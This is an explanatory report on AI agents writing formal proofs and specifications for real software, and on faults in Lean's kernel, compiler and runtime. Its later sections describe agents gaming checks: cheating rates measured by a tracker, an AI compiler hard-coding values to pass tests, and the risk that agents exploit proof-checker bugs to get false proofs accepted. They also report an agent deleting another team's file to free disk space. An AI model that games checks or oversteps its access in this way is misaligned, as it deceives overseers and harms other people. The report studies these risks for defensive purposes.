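Suppose a program needs the gap between the largest and smallest numbers in a list. A new method, `Spread`, calls `Largest` and a similar method called `Smallest`:

```
method Spread(a: seq<int>) returns (d: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures d >= 0
{
  var hi := Largest(a);
  var lo := Smallest(a);
  d := hi - lo;
}
```

When Dafny checks `Spread`, it uses only the specifications of the other two methods, often called contracts, and not their bodies. It confirms that the list is non-empty at each call, as the preconditions require, and then relies on the postconditions. `Smallest` guarantees that `lo` is in the list, and `Largest` guarantees that nothing in the list exceeds `hi`. So `lo` is at most `hi`, and `hi - lo` cannot be negative.

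If `Smallest` had no postconditions, Dafny would reject `Spread`, even if the body of `Smallest` were correct. Existing software usually has this problem, because hardly any internal function has a formal specification. To verify such a program, a person or a tool must first write a contract for each function the proof depends on. Each contract must be strong enough to verify the function's callers and still be true of its body.

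Contracts get longer when programs share memory. `Largest` takes a Dafny sequence, which never changes, but most programs keep their lists in memory that other code can modify. A contract then has to state which memory a method may change. Otherwise, when checking `Spread`, the verifier could not assume that the list is the same for `Smallest` as it was for `Largest`.

Concurrency, where several parts of a program run at once, is harder still. Suppose `Largest` is scanning the list 3, 7, 5 and has passed the first element when another part of the program changes the 3 to a 9. `Largest` returns 7, although the list now contains a 9. None of its lines is wrong, but the other code broke an invariant that had held until then. The proof has to cover everything the other code might do at each moment, or show that a lock stops it from changing the list during the scan.

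Requirements also change. If someone replaces the loop in `Largest` with a faster one, `Spread` needs no new proof. But if the owner decides that `Largest` should return 0 for an empty list, the result is no longer always in the list, and every method that relied on that guarantee needs checking again. Some updates to seL4 took so much work because they changed guarantees in this way.

Larger programs also give a prover more chances to fail, and a single function it cannot prove leaves a gap in the proof of the whole program. If a prover succeeds on 95% of functions and its failures are independent, it will complete a program of 100 functions less than 1% of the time. With a success rate of 99.9%, it would do so about 90% of the time.

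### Proofs inside real repositories

The early test of single functions in Verus was VerusBench, a set of 150 small, self-contained tasks, of which a system called AutoVerus solved 91%. Zhong and Si (2025) considered that benchmark nearly exhausted and built a harder one, RVBench, in *Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models*. RVBench draws on four verified Rust projects: a security module for virtual machines, a framework for controllers in cloud systems, a distributed key-value store, and a set of parsers.

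RVBench has 755 tasks. Each gives the model a function and its specification with the proof removed. The model must write a proof that passes Verus inside the whole project, without changing the code or the specification. Zhong and Si left out every function that Verus could verify without help. The original proofs average 16 lines, about twice as many as in VerusBench. A bigger difference is that 673 of the tasks (89%) need a lemma from elsewhere in the project, while none of the VerusBench tasks do.

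Their tool, RagVerus, therefore searches the project before the model writes anything. It indexes every function by its code and by a plain-language summary, so it can find a relevant lemma that looks nothing like the task. The model then receives the lemmas it may need, along with similar functions and their finished proofs. On the existing benchmark, with a tight limit on computing, this retrieval tripled the success rate. On RVBench it brought a relative improvement of 27%, which would take a tool from 20 solved tasks to about 25. Finding the right lemma evidently helps, but proofs in real projects remain hard for other reasons.

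*VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) separates the difficulty of writing a proof from that of finding the definitions it needs. Its 849 tasks also come from verified Rust systems, but each is a single file that contains all the necessary definitions, so a model can fail only at writing the proof. A separate track puts the tasks back into their repositories. The benchmark also has a hard subset, made up mostly of tasks that no tested combination of model and agent could prove.

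*From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) describes the agent that accompanies the benchmark. Verus checks the current code, one component reads the error message, and another picks one of 35 possible repairs, such as adding a lemma or splitting a property into parts. One of 15 specialized sub-agents then makes the repair. The loop ends after 20 attempts or 20 minutes, a small budget by current standards. The agents that proved all of VeriContest had up to three hours per theorem and no fixed list of repairs.

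Proofs about code can also be harder than proofs in mathematics. Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verification of Software Systems*, tested one agent, AutoRocq, on both. It proved 48.0% of a set of mathematical lemmas but only 30.9% of a set from C programs, which a tool called Frama-C had generated from each program and its annotations.

One of the statements AutoRocq proved was that a loop counter equals 10 when the loop ends. This simple claim came with six assumptions about arithmetic, number ranges and the path through the program, most of them useful at only one point in the proof. Before each step, AutoRocq decides whether to try a tactic or ask Rocq for more information. Here, it searched the library for facts about absolute values and found the one it needed. It tried 59 tactics, of which 48 failed, and the proof took 157 seconds. In another test, on memory-management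 code from the Linux kernel, AutoRocq proved 12 lemmas, while five earlier tools each proved between two and ten.

Newer systems do far better on lemmas from real projects. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* compares several provers on 100 tasks from VeriSoftBench. Gemini 3 Pro solved 65%, Harmonic's Aristotle 69% and the company's own Aleph 94%. Lwin's framework reached 100 tasks with general coding agents. On this evidence, a strong agent with enough time can now prove most individual lemmas from real repositories.

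These scores still leave out much of the work of verifying a new program. The tasks come from finished projects, so the model benefits from developers having already written the contracts, chosen the definitions and divided the argument into lemmas that were true and provable. The 22.2% for P³ comes from tasks that also required the agent to write the program, which probably explains part of the difference.

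### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic worked with the verification company Theorem on 123 open-source libraries that nobody had prepared for verification. The usual obstacle to such a project is that the libraries have no specifications, so the researchers used tests that people had already written.

All 123 libraries are part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing. A fuzz test is a short program that receives arbitrary bytes, converts them into the inputs a library function takes, and calls the function. Another program, the fuzzer, runs the test on a huge number of generated inputs and checks for crashes. A fuzz test for `Largest` might turn the bytes into a list of numbers, stop if the list is empty, call `Largest`, and assert that the result is in the list.

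A fuzz test is already close to a specification. Running the fuzzer shows that the program did not crash on the inputs it tried, while the corresponding theorem covers every input below a size limit, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives as 64 MB. The number of possible inputs below that limit has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try a meaningful share of them. For each of 239 entry points, Claude proved that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

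OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes the conversion from fuzz test to specification as automatic. Claude then wrote the proofs in Rocq. They total 180 million lines, or roughly 750,000 for each entry point. The proof for one compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 for each instruction.

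This pipeline was almost fully automatic from conversion to proof, but people had set its goal years earlier when they wrote the fuzz tests. For each test, they chose which function to call, how to prepare its input, and what to assert about the result. Such a specification has some advantages over one that a model writes from a request. It does not depend on the model that later proves it, and it runs as ordinary code. It is also unlikely to rest on impossible assumptions, since developers have been running these tests on real inputs and would probably notice if no input reached the library.

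The weakness of relying on fuzz tests is that they were not written to list everything a user of the library needs. The project has 239 entry points, about two per library, and the proofs do not cover functions that no fuzz test calls. For the functions that the tests do call, not crashing is a weak requirement. A version of `Largest` that always returned 0 would satisfy it, unless the fuzz test included an assertion about the result.

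Trying to prove even modest requirements exposed many bugs. According to OpenNET, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds that fuzz testing had missed. In libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, certain inputs could make the program write past the end of a buffer. Nobody can prove that a program never crashes if it sometimes does, so the proof attempt gets stuck at the faulty case until someone repairs the code.

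Claude proved a stronger result for one further program, showing that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the format's published standard. The people who wrote the standard had supplied the specification, which describes the right output as well as the absence of crashes.

#### From a modelled machine to real ones

The proofs describe programs compiled for RISC-V, a comparatively simple type of processor, and running in a mathematical model of Linux. OpenNET lists three things the model leaves out: concurrent threads, libraries loaded while a program runs, and hardware faults. Most users of these libraries have different processors, and their systems do load libraries while programs run, so the no-crash theorems apply to versions of the libraries that few people run.

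*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows how much harder verification is on a common platform. The project covers x86, the processor type in most PCs and servers, and glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Before its own code starts, a simple C program on x86 with glibc goes through about ten times as many distinct instructions as it does on RISC-V with musl, the smaller C library that Anthropic and Theorem used.

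Some of those instructions belong to `strcmp`, a function that compares two strings. The musl version compiled for RISC-V has 14 instructions and four branches. The glibc version used on the project's processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps because it was optimized by hand for speed. Every program that starts up this way runs `strcmp`, so a proof about even the simplest program must account for it.

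The project began in mid-September 2026, combining frontier models with expert guidance. By the end of October it had produced a proof that covers every run of one program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. The theorem guarantees how any run that reaches the program's main function will end, but it does not rule out a crash during start-up. It assumes one specific processor and, like the RISC-V proofs, covers a single thread with no libraries loaded at run time. The proof shows that this kind of work is possible on complex hardware, but nobody has yet shown that the method extends to hundreds of ordinary x86 programs.

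### When the goal needs an expert

Fuzz tests cannot express most of what people want from a secure messaging app. For example, a program can lack both forward secrecy and post-compromise security without ever crashing. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals a user's keys today still cannot read yesterday's messages. Post-compromise security means that a conversation becomes private again some time after such a theft.

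*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves properties like these for libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the Signal app. Its system uses the second arrangement on a large scale. An agent writes the specification in Lean under human guidance, and people approve it. A team of other agents then searches for proofs unsupervised. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification.

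The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. People had to trust the specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions, which together were about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% as many. (The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower figure of over three million lines of proof.) The theorems cover the handshake that starts a conversation and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys during the conversation. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe them as the first proofs to connect a protocol's security guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

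The work took four weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). It covered a small command-line program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people. The proofs therefore leave out much of the library, including its key-generation code. They also assume that the underlying cryptographic operations are secure. The main analysis addresses attackers with ordinary computers, and a separate, more abstract proof covers the handshake's secrecy against a future quantum computer.

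The researchers also tested whether the specification was strong enough to rule out real bugs. They put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program, and machine-checked proofs showed that each version violated one of the security theorems. This is the same idea as testing a specification for `Largest` with a wrong output, applied to a whole program. It is direct evidence that the specification isn't vacuous, but only for faults similar to the two they chose.

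The Signal project covered far less code than the 123 libraries but proved much more about it, because the specifications came from different sources. Not crashing means the same thing for every library, so one automatic conversion could serve all of them. Forward secrecy had to be defined specifically for the Signal protocol, in terms of which keys an attacker obtains and when, and only people who know the protocol can get such a definition right. Nobody has tried both approaches on the same large program, so it is unknown how well a model would have written the Signal specification on its own.

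### Programs that are their own definition

Many large programs have no specification to approve or standard to consult. Even Python, one of the most popular programming languages, has no document that defines it precisely. In practice, the behaviour of CPython, the program that runs most Python code, defines the language. CPython's C code alone is hundreds of thousands of lines long.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 agents produce a formal description of the code by copying each function into Lean line by line, including its quirks. One function calculates how many numbers are in a range, such as four for the numbers from 0 up to 10 in steps of 3. The Lean copy uses C's arithmetic, which wraps around to zero past a certain size, instead of ordinary integers, because this wraparound could cause errors in the original.

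Before an agent proves anything about a copy, it runs the copy and the real function on tens of thousands of inputs and compares the results. A second agent, which did not write the copy, then reviews the work. By November 9, 2026, 4,071 functions had passed this review, and the project had 613,318 lines of Lean and 18,898 theorems and lemmas. These functions make up 16% of CPython, including 35% of the built-in types but only 10% of the interpreter's core.

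The project produced 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Many of the problems occur in unusual cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while the dictionary is searching for it. The manual hardly mentions such cases, but a proof must specify what happens in them.

Copying the code avoids the need for a specification, but it also loses the independent check that a specification provides. If CPython does something its designers never intended, a faithful copy does the same, so comparing the two won't reveal the problem. Somebody still has to read a theorem about the copy and decide whether the behaviour it describes is a bug.

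A formal description also has to match the program, and a model can write one that looks right but doesn't match. SysMoBench tests this on real distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. Concurrency makes these systems especially hard to describe. Models' descriptions scored near 100% on syntax, but only about 46% on conformance to the code. In Anthropic and Theorem's project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved it correct against a formal account of the language. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on this interpreter and on CPython, and OpenNET reports that the results agreed in 99.95% of cases. The disagreements were known special cases. This is a much closer match than in SysMoBench, but individual Python programs are easier to compare than the possible behaviours of a network.

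Such descriptions can be useful even without a complete proof. Tolmach and Klaus point out that developers can use a formal model to generate tests, check later versions of the software, or produce code.

### What people can review

Nobody will read the proofs from these projects. The last column of the table assumes that someone reads 200 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year.

| Project | Source of the goal | Lines of formal text | Years to read |
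|---|---|---|---|
| 123 libraries | Existing fuzz tests | 180 million | 450 |
| Signal | Specification approved by people | 6.5 million | 16 |
| xv6 | Specification that researchers developed with agents | 1.6 million | 4 |
| CPython (16%) | The program's own code | 613,318 | 1.5 |

This rules out having a person follow every step of the proof, which is one version of the third arrangement. Checking only the specifications is more realistic. At the same speed, the 26,000 trusted lines behind the Signal proofs would take 130 hours, or a little over three working weeks. Part of that work is needed only once, because the description of the processor can be reused for the next program. Leip likewise argues that, in the x86 project, the proof checker and the model of the machine need validating once, and only the statements about each program are new.

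Approval is much less practical if a person has to review the contract of every internal function. At five minutes each, 1,000 contracts would take 83 hours. If 5% of them were wrong and the reviewer caught half of those, as in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, 25 wrong contracts would remain. The reviewer is also likely to be less careful with the 900th contract than with the first.

Most of those approvals are unnecessary, because the verifier checks each internal contract against both the code that implements it and the code that relies on it. If a model gives `Smallest` too weak a contract, Dafny cannot prove the guarantee of `Spread`. If the contract is too strong, the body of `Smallest` will not meet it. If the precondition of `Smallest` is too narrow, Dafny will reject the call inside `Spread`. Once everything verifies, the guarantee of `Spread` holds regardless of the internal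 contracts. A person who wants only that guarantee need only approve the contract of `Spread` and any definitions it uses.

This works only if the outer contract is complete. The contract for `Spread` guarantees only that its result is not negative. Suppose a model wrote a contract for `Smallest` that guarantees only that its result is in the list, and a body that always returns the first element. For the list 5, 3, 7, `Spread` would return 2 instead of 4, and every proof would still be valid. A stronger contract for `Spread` would prevent this, such as one stating that two elements differ by exactly `d` and no two differ by more. With the weak contract, a person would have to read further down to find the mistake in `Smallest`.

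The no-crash theorems for the 123 libraries are weak outer contracts of this kind. Their guarantee against crashes is reliable, but internal functions can usually return wrong answers without violating it. Internal contracts are therefore safer to leave to a machine when the outer contract is complete, but worth a person's time when it is partial. People should also read any contract that the proof assumes without checking, such as one for an unverified library that the program calls.

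Dividing a program into parts with contracts helps the machines as well. The prover that succeeds on 95% of functions would almost always fail if it had to prove all 100 functions in one attempt. With fixed contracts, it can retry each function alone and would need about 105 attempts in total on average, if each retry has the same chance of success. Several agents can work at once without interfering, and each needs to see only the contracts around its own function. After a change to the program, the verifier shows which parts need new proofs.

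The saving depends on having good contracts. If a contract is false or too weak for its callers, retries won't help until somebody revises it. In large projects, people have often helped most by working on the contracts. Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean, describes how the computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker in the compiler for Move, a language for smart contracts. The borrow checker decides whether a program's references to memory are safe. The project produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI.

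Claude, in versions now several generations old, repaired proofs, applied known patterns to new cases and handled the routine parts, but Sergey had to supply new proof strategies. Reasoning about function calls took two days, because a proof about one function had to combine with proofs about the functions it calls. The xv6 project needed even more direction, with almost one prompt per line of code, although not all prompts concerned the proof.

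These examples suggest that some human help with the structure of a large proof is useful, but they do not show that it will remain necessary. Planning methods such as P³ already choose programs and lemmas together on small tasks. Once people had approved the specification, the agents in the Signal project found their proofs without supervision, and those proofs were far larger in total than Sergey's.

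Agents can also help people decide which code to review. In the Signal project, they flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review, EconoTimes reports. For a program with 100,000 lines, this would leave about 1,000 to read, which would take five hours at the speed assumed above. But the reviewer then depends on the agents' judgment of what is doubtful. An agent that has misunderstood a requirement may be confident about the lines it got wrong and leave them in the 99% that nobody reads.

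## Errors outside the proof

Suppose a person has approved exactly the right specification for `Largest`, and a verifier has accepted the proof. The program can still crash or return a wrong answer, because the proof assumes that a lot of other software works correctly. That software, along with any unproved facts the proof relies on, makes up the trusted base. In 2026, researchers reported faults in every layer of it:

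| Layer | What has to be right | A fault from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's core | It rejects every invalid proof | Lean's kernel accepted a "disproof" of a famous conjecture |
| Axioms and assumptions | Everything accepted without proof is true | Lemmas in Lwin's test repositories rested on unproved claims |
| Compiler | The compiled program does what the verified definition does | A compiled string function in Lean disagreed with its definition |
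| Runtime | Supporting code, such as memory allocation, works | Lean's runtime could reserve far too little memory |
| Model of the machine | The processor and operating system behave as described | The model of a process in *SafeJIT* had two bugs |

The size of each layer depends on the tools. The verifier's core includes a whole solver in Dafny but only a small kernel in Lean. Proving facts about the compiled program, as Anthropic and Theorem did for the 123 libraries, removes the need to trust the compiler. Keles adds that one machine model can then serve programs in many languages, but people still have to trust that model and the model of Linux.

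### lean-zip and the runtime

The compression library lean-zip shows how a program can fail even though its proofs are valid. To create it, Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO had Claude convert the widely used C library zlib to Lean. According to de Moura, Claude first wrote a readable Lean version, which passed zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved its main properties. Claude had little human guidance and no special tools or training for proofs.

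The main theorem guarantees that compressing any data under 1 GB, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. The size limit is there because the proof needed a bound on how long decompression could run, and de Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. The theorem would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, a possibility that the zlib tests help to rule out.

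Agents have since made the library faster, with Lean rechecking the proof after each change. Lorica reports that lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust implementation took 5.77. Other libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, April 2026) describes fuzz testing a verified version of zlib. The post names lean-zip and quotes its main theorem, so this is the same library that de Moura describes, although de Moura mentions one agent and Gopinathan ten. Gopinathan deleted the theorems and documentation so that the testing agent would not learn that the code was verified and give up early. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, executing the code more than 105 million times.

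The fuzzers found no memory errors in the code Lean generated from the library, but they found two faults elsewhere. Both involved the header of a ZIP file, which records how much compressed data the file contains. The library passed this number to Lean's runtime without checking it against the file's actual size.

To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. But 64-bit numbers wrap around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a header claimed that size, the calculation was

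```
(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 23   (modulo 2^64)
```

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into that space. Data written past the reserved space would overwrite other memory, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the fault, and every version of Lean 4 up to that point had it.

The other fault appeared when the header gave a size of several exabytes, which is implausibly large but too small to wrap around. The program tried to reserve more memory than the machine had and crashed. The ordinary `unzip` program avoids this by checking the stated size first.

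The proofs did not rule out the crash because nobody had proved anything about the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP headers. A theorem could have covered that part, and even a list of the modules without theorems would have shown the gap.

More theorems about lean-zip's data, by contrast, would not have exposed the runtime fault. Lean's logic treats an array as a sequence of bytes, and creating one cannot overwrite anything. When the program runs, C++ code allocates memory for the array, and every Lean proof assumes that this code is correct. Checking the size in the header would have protected lean-zip from the attack, but other Lean programs would still have had the fault.

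### When compiled code disagrees with its definition

A similar problem can arise in the compiler. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that one of Lean's string functions behaved differently once compiled. When a program requested one byte at an enormously high position in a string, the function's definition gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

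Lean has an optional command, `native_decide`, that lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code. Trail of Bits used it to prove that the same piece of text was both empty and not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so they then "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem from this one.

Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and here the list included an extra axiom for the compiled result. A mathematician who allows only Lean's three standard axioms would have rejected the proof. But that rule would not protect someone who runs a verified program. A developer could prove a program correct from the string function's definition, using only the standard axioms, and the compiled program could still return the wrong string. Lean's developers fixed the memory-safety part of the fault about three hours after the report and the remaining mismatch five days after it.

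### The bug in Lean's kernel

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

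*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the bug to how Lean's kernel checks data types that refer to themselves inside other types, such as a tree made of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel builds a simpler helper type and checks that. If the definition passed along a parameter that none of the data used, the parameter disappeared from the helper type and the kernel never checked it. Someone could hide a meaningless expression there, use it to prove `False`, a statement with no valid proof, and then "prove" that any program met any specification.

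Lean normally checks these expressions before they reach the kernel, so to exploit the bug, the proof had to include code that built the definition and sent it to the kernel directly.

The nanoda checker did examine the hidden expression but accepted it because of an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the kernel bug, so only people using an older version were exposed. According to Lean's release notes for July 2026, the exploit worked even through comparator, Lean's recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

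Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report. The false disproof is the only result that de Moura identifies as depending on the bug. A proof is unlikely to depend on the bug by accident, because Lean's ordinary checks reject the expression needed to trigger it.

People found more bugs by using AI to search for them. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several others in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of the first group. But Lean's release notes for August 2026 describe a later false proof that nanoda also accepted. They also describe a reference-counting fault in Lean's runtime that someone could have used to prove `False` on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The official kernel runs on this runtime, so a runtime fault can make the kernel faulty too.

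Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blames the design of Lean's kernel, which has built-in rules for complicated data types. Systems such as HOL Light construct these types from a few basic principles outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot create a contradiction. Paulson also wrote, on July 30, that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught Selsam's first group. Paulson's point about design still holds, since a kernel that does less has fewer places for bugs.

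Lean's developers have kept the design, though they are simplifying it, and have started to verify the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) introduces con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. If ordinary set theory is consistent, con-leche's checking algorithm can never accept a proof of `False`. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the compiled checker give a wrong result, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof would need to exploit faults in two separate compilers or runtimes to pass both versions. A single command now checks a proof with the official kernel and four others.

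### Whether agents would exploit a bug

Kernel bugs are more dangerous if agents use them to avoid difficult proofs. Agents do cheat on other tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often, and in December 2026 the rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free disk space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

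These rates don't show how often agents would attack a proof checker, which is much harder than deleting a file. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* having seen no agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. But a pipeline that keeps retrying gives an agent many opportunities. The risk is greatest when the program is wrong and the agent isn't allowed to change it, because no valid proof exists and the pipeline can only accept a false one.

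The Lean manual therefore puts AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as malicious ones, and recommends comparator for both.

### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, proposes a fuller procedure in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He gives four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI.

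| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Read the statement and the definitions it uses |
| Does the code compile? | Compile it in a sandbox |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Compare the statement with a trusted copy and list the axioms |
| Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel? | Run other kernels on it |

Buzzard illustrates the first question with this attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

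```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, the natural numbers ℕ include zero. When *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. Lean compiles it because a false statement can still be well formed.

A person who knows Lean would notice this quickly, but some statements take far more reading. Axiom, an AI company, has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which would take 28 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. Buzzard considers the proof itself the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a mistake in them would probably make the theorem false. This reasoning is much weaker for programs, since leaving something out of a specification usually makes the proof easier.

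Readers also need to check that the Lean theorem is the one they care about. Buzzard found that for about 38 of 290 recent OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

Computers can answer the other three questions, though this can require powerful ones. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 cores. The sandbox matters because AI-written code could, in principle, delete files while it compiles.

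For the third question, Lean provides comparator, a tool that checks that the proof has the same statement as a separate trusted file and uses only permitted axioms. A person still has to supply or approve the trusted file. An agent can also reduce how much a person has to read. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard had an agent flag every line of the Fermat project that was neither a definition nor a proof, and it returned only about 100. Those lines should include any code that sends definitions directly to the kernel.

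Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to 26 Lean files behind an AI-written website. All 26 passed six kernels. Two no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems now used an extra standard axiom, because Lean's library had changed. The errors in meaning all fell under the first question, with 13 statements on the website that overstated what the files proved. Agents compared the statements with the files, so this check doesn't require a person, but no kernel can confirm that an agent has read correctly.

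Buzzard wrote the four questions for mathematics, where theorems don't have to be run. The compression code in lean-zip could pass all four and still run on a faulty runtime. Accepting a verified program therefore also requires, at a minimum, testing the compiled version.

### Testing as well as proving

Keles's case for testing begins with how easily people can check a bug report. A finished proof needs no human review, but people still have to review the definitions, the model of the machine and the verifier, which is hard. Because a proof covers every input, a mistake in any of these can undermine the whole result. A bug report concerns one input, and anyone can run the program on it. For example, someone who has never seen a Lean proof can open Gopinathan's ZIP file and watch the program fail.

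People used to trust verified systems such as CompCert and seL4 partly because other experts had reviewed them and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified software" by perhaps a thousand, which is far too much for that kind of review. He wants people to stop using the phrase and instead state which program they verified, which properties they proved, and what the proof assumes.

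This is a strong argument for believing a bug report, but a weaker one for believing a program that has passed its tests. De Moura, who considers testing and proof complementary, points out that an AI-written C compiler hard-coded values to pass its tests. His February 2026 claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is true only if the kernel is sound, as the false Collatz disproof showed five months later.

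The main reply to Keles is that developers can fix a fault in the trusted base once, and the fix covers every program that relies on it. A corrected runtime protects all Lean programs built with it, and a verified kernel rules out a class of bugs. The kernel exploit is now a public test, Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, that the developers of any Lean checker can run. Specification errors are different because every new program has its own specification, which can contain new mistakes.

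The reply is right about the runtime, compiler and kernel faults, with some limits. A shared fault affects every program until someone finds it. Even then, a fix helps only after people upgrade, recheck their proofs and rebuild their programs. Upgrading can also break proofs, as two of the 26 files on the AI-written website show. New faults will also appear as Lean changes. When the kernel bug became public, Openwall (2026) reported de Moura's comment that "this is going to keep happening" because AI is so good at exploiting these bugs.

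The reply also does not cover the crash in lean-zip's header-reading code. Other programs will have unproved parts too, but testing those parts need not take much human time. Claude set up and ran the fuzzers for lean-zip over a weekend, and a fully automatic pipeline could do the same for every program before releasing it.
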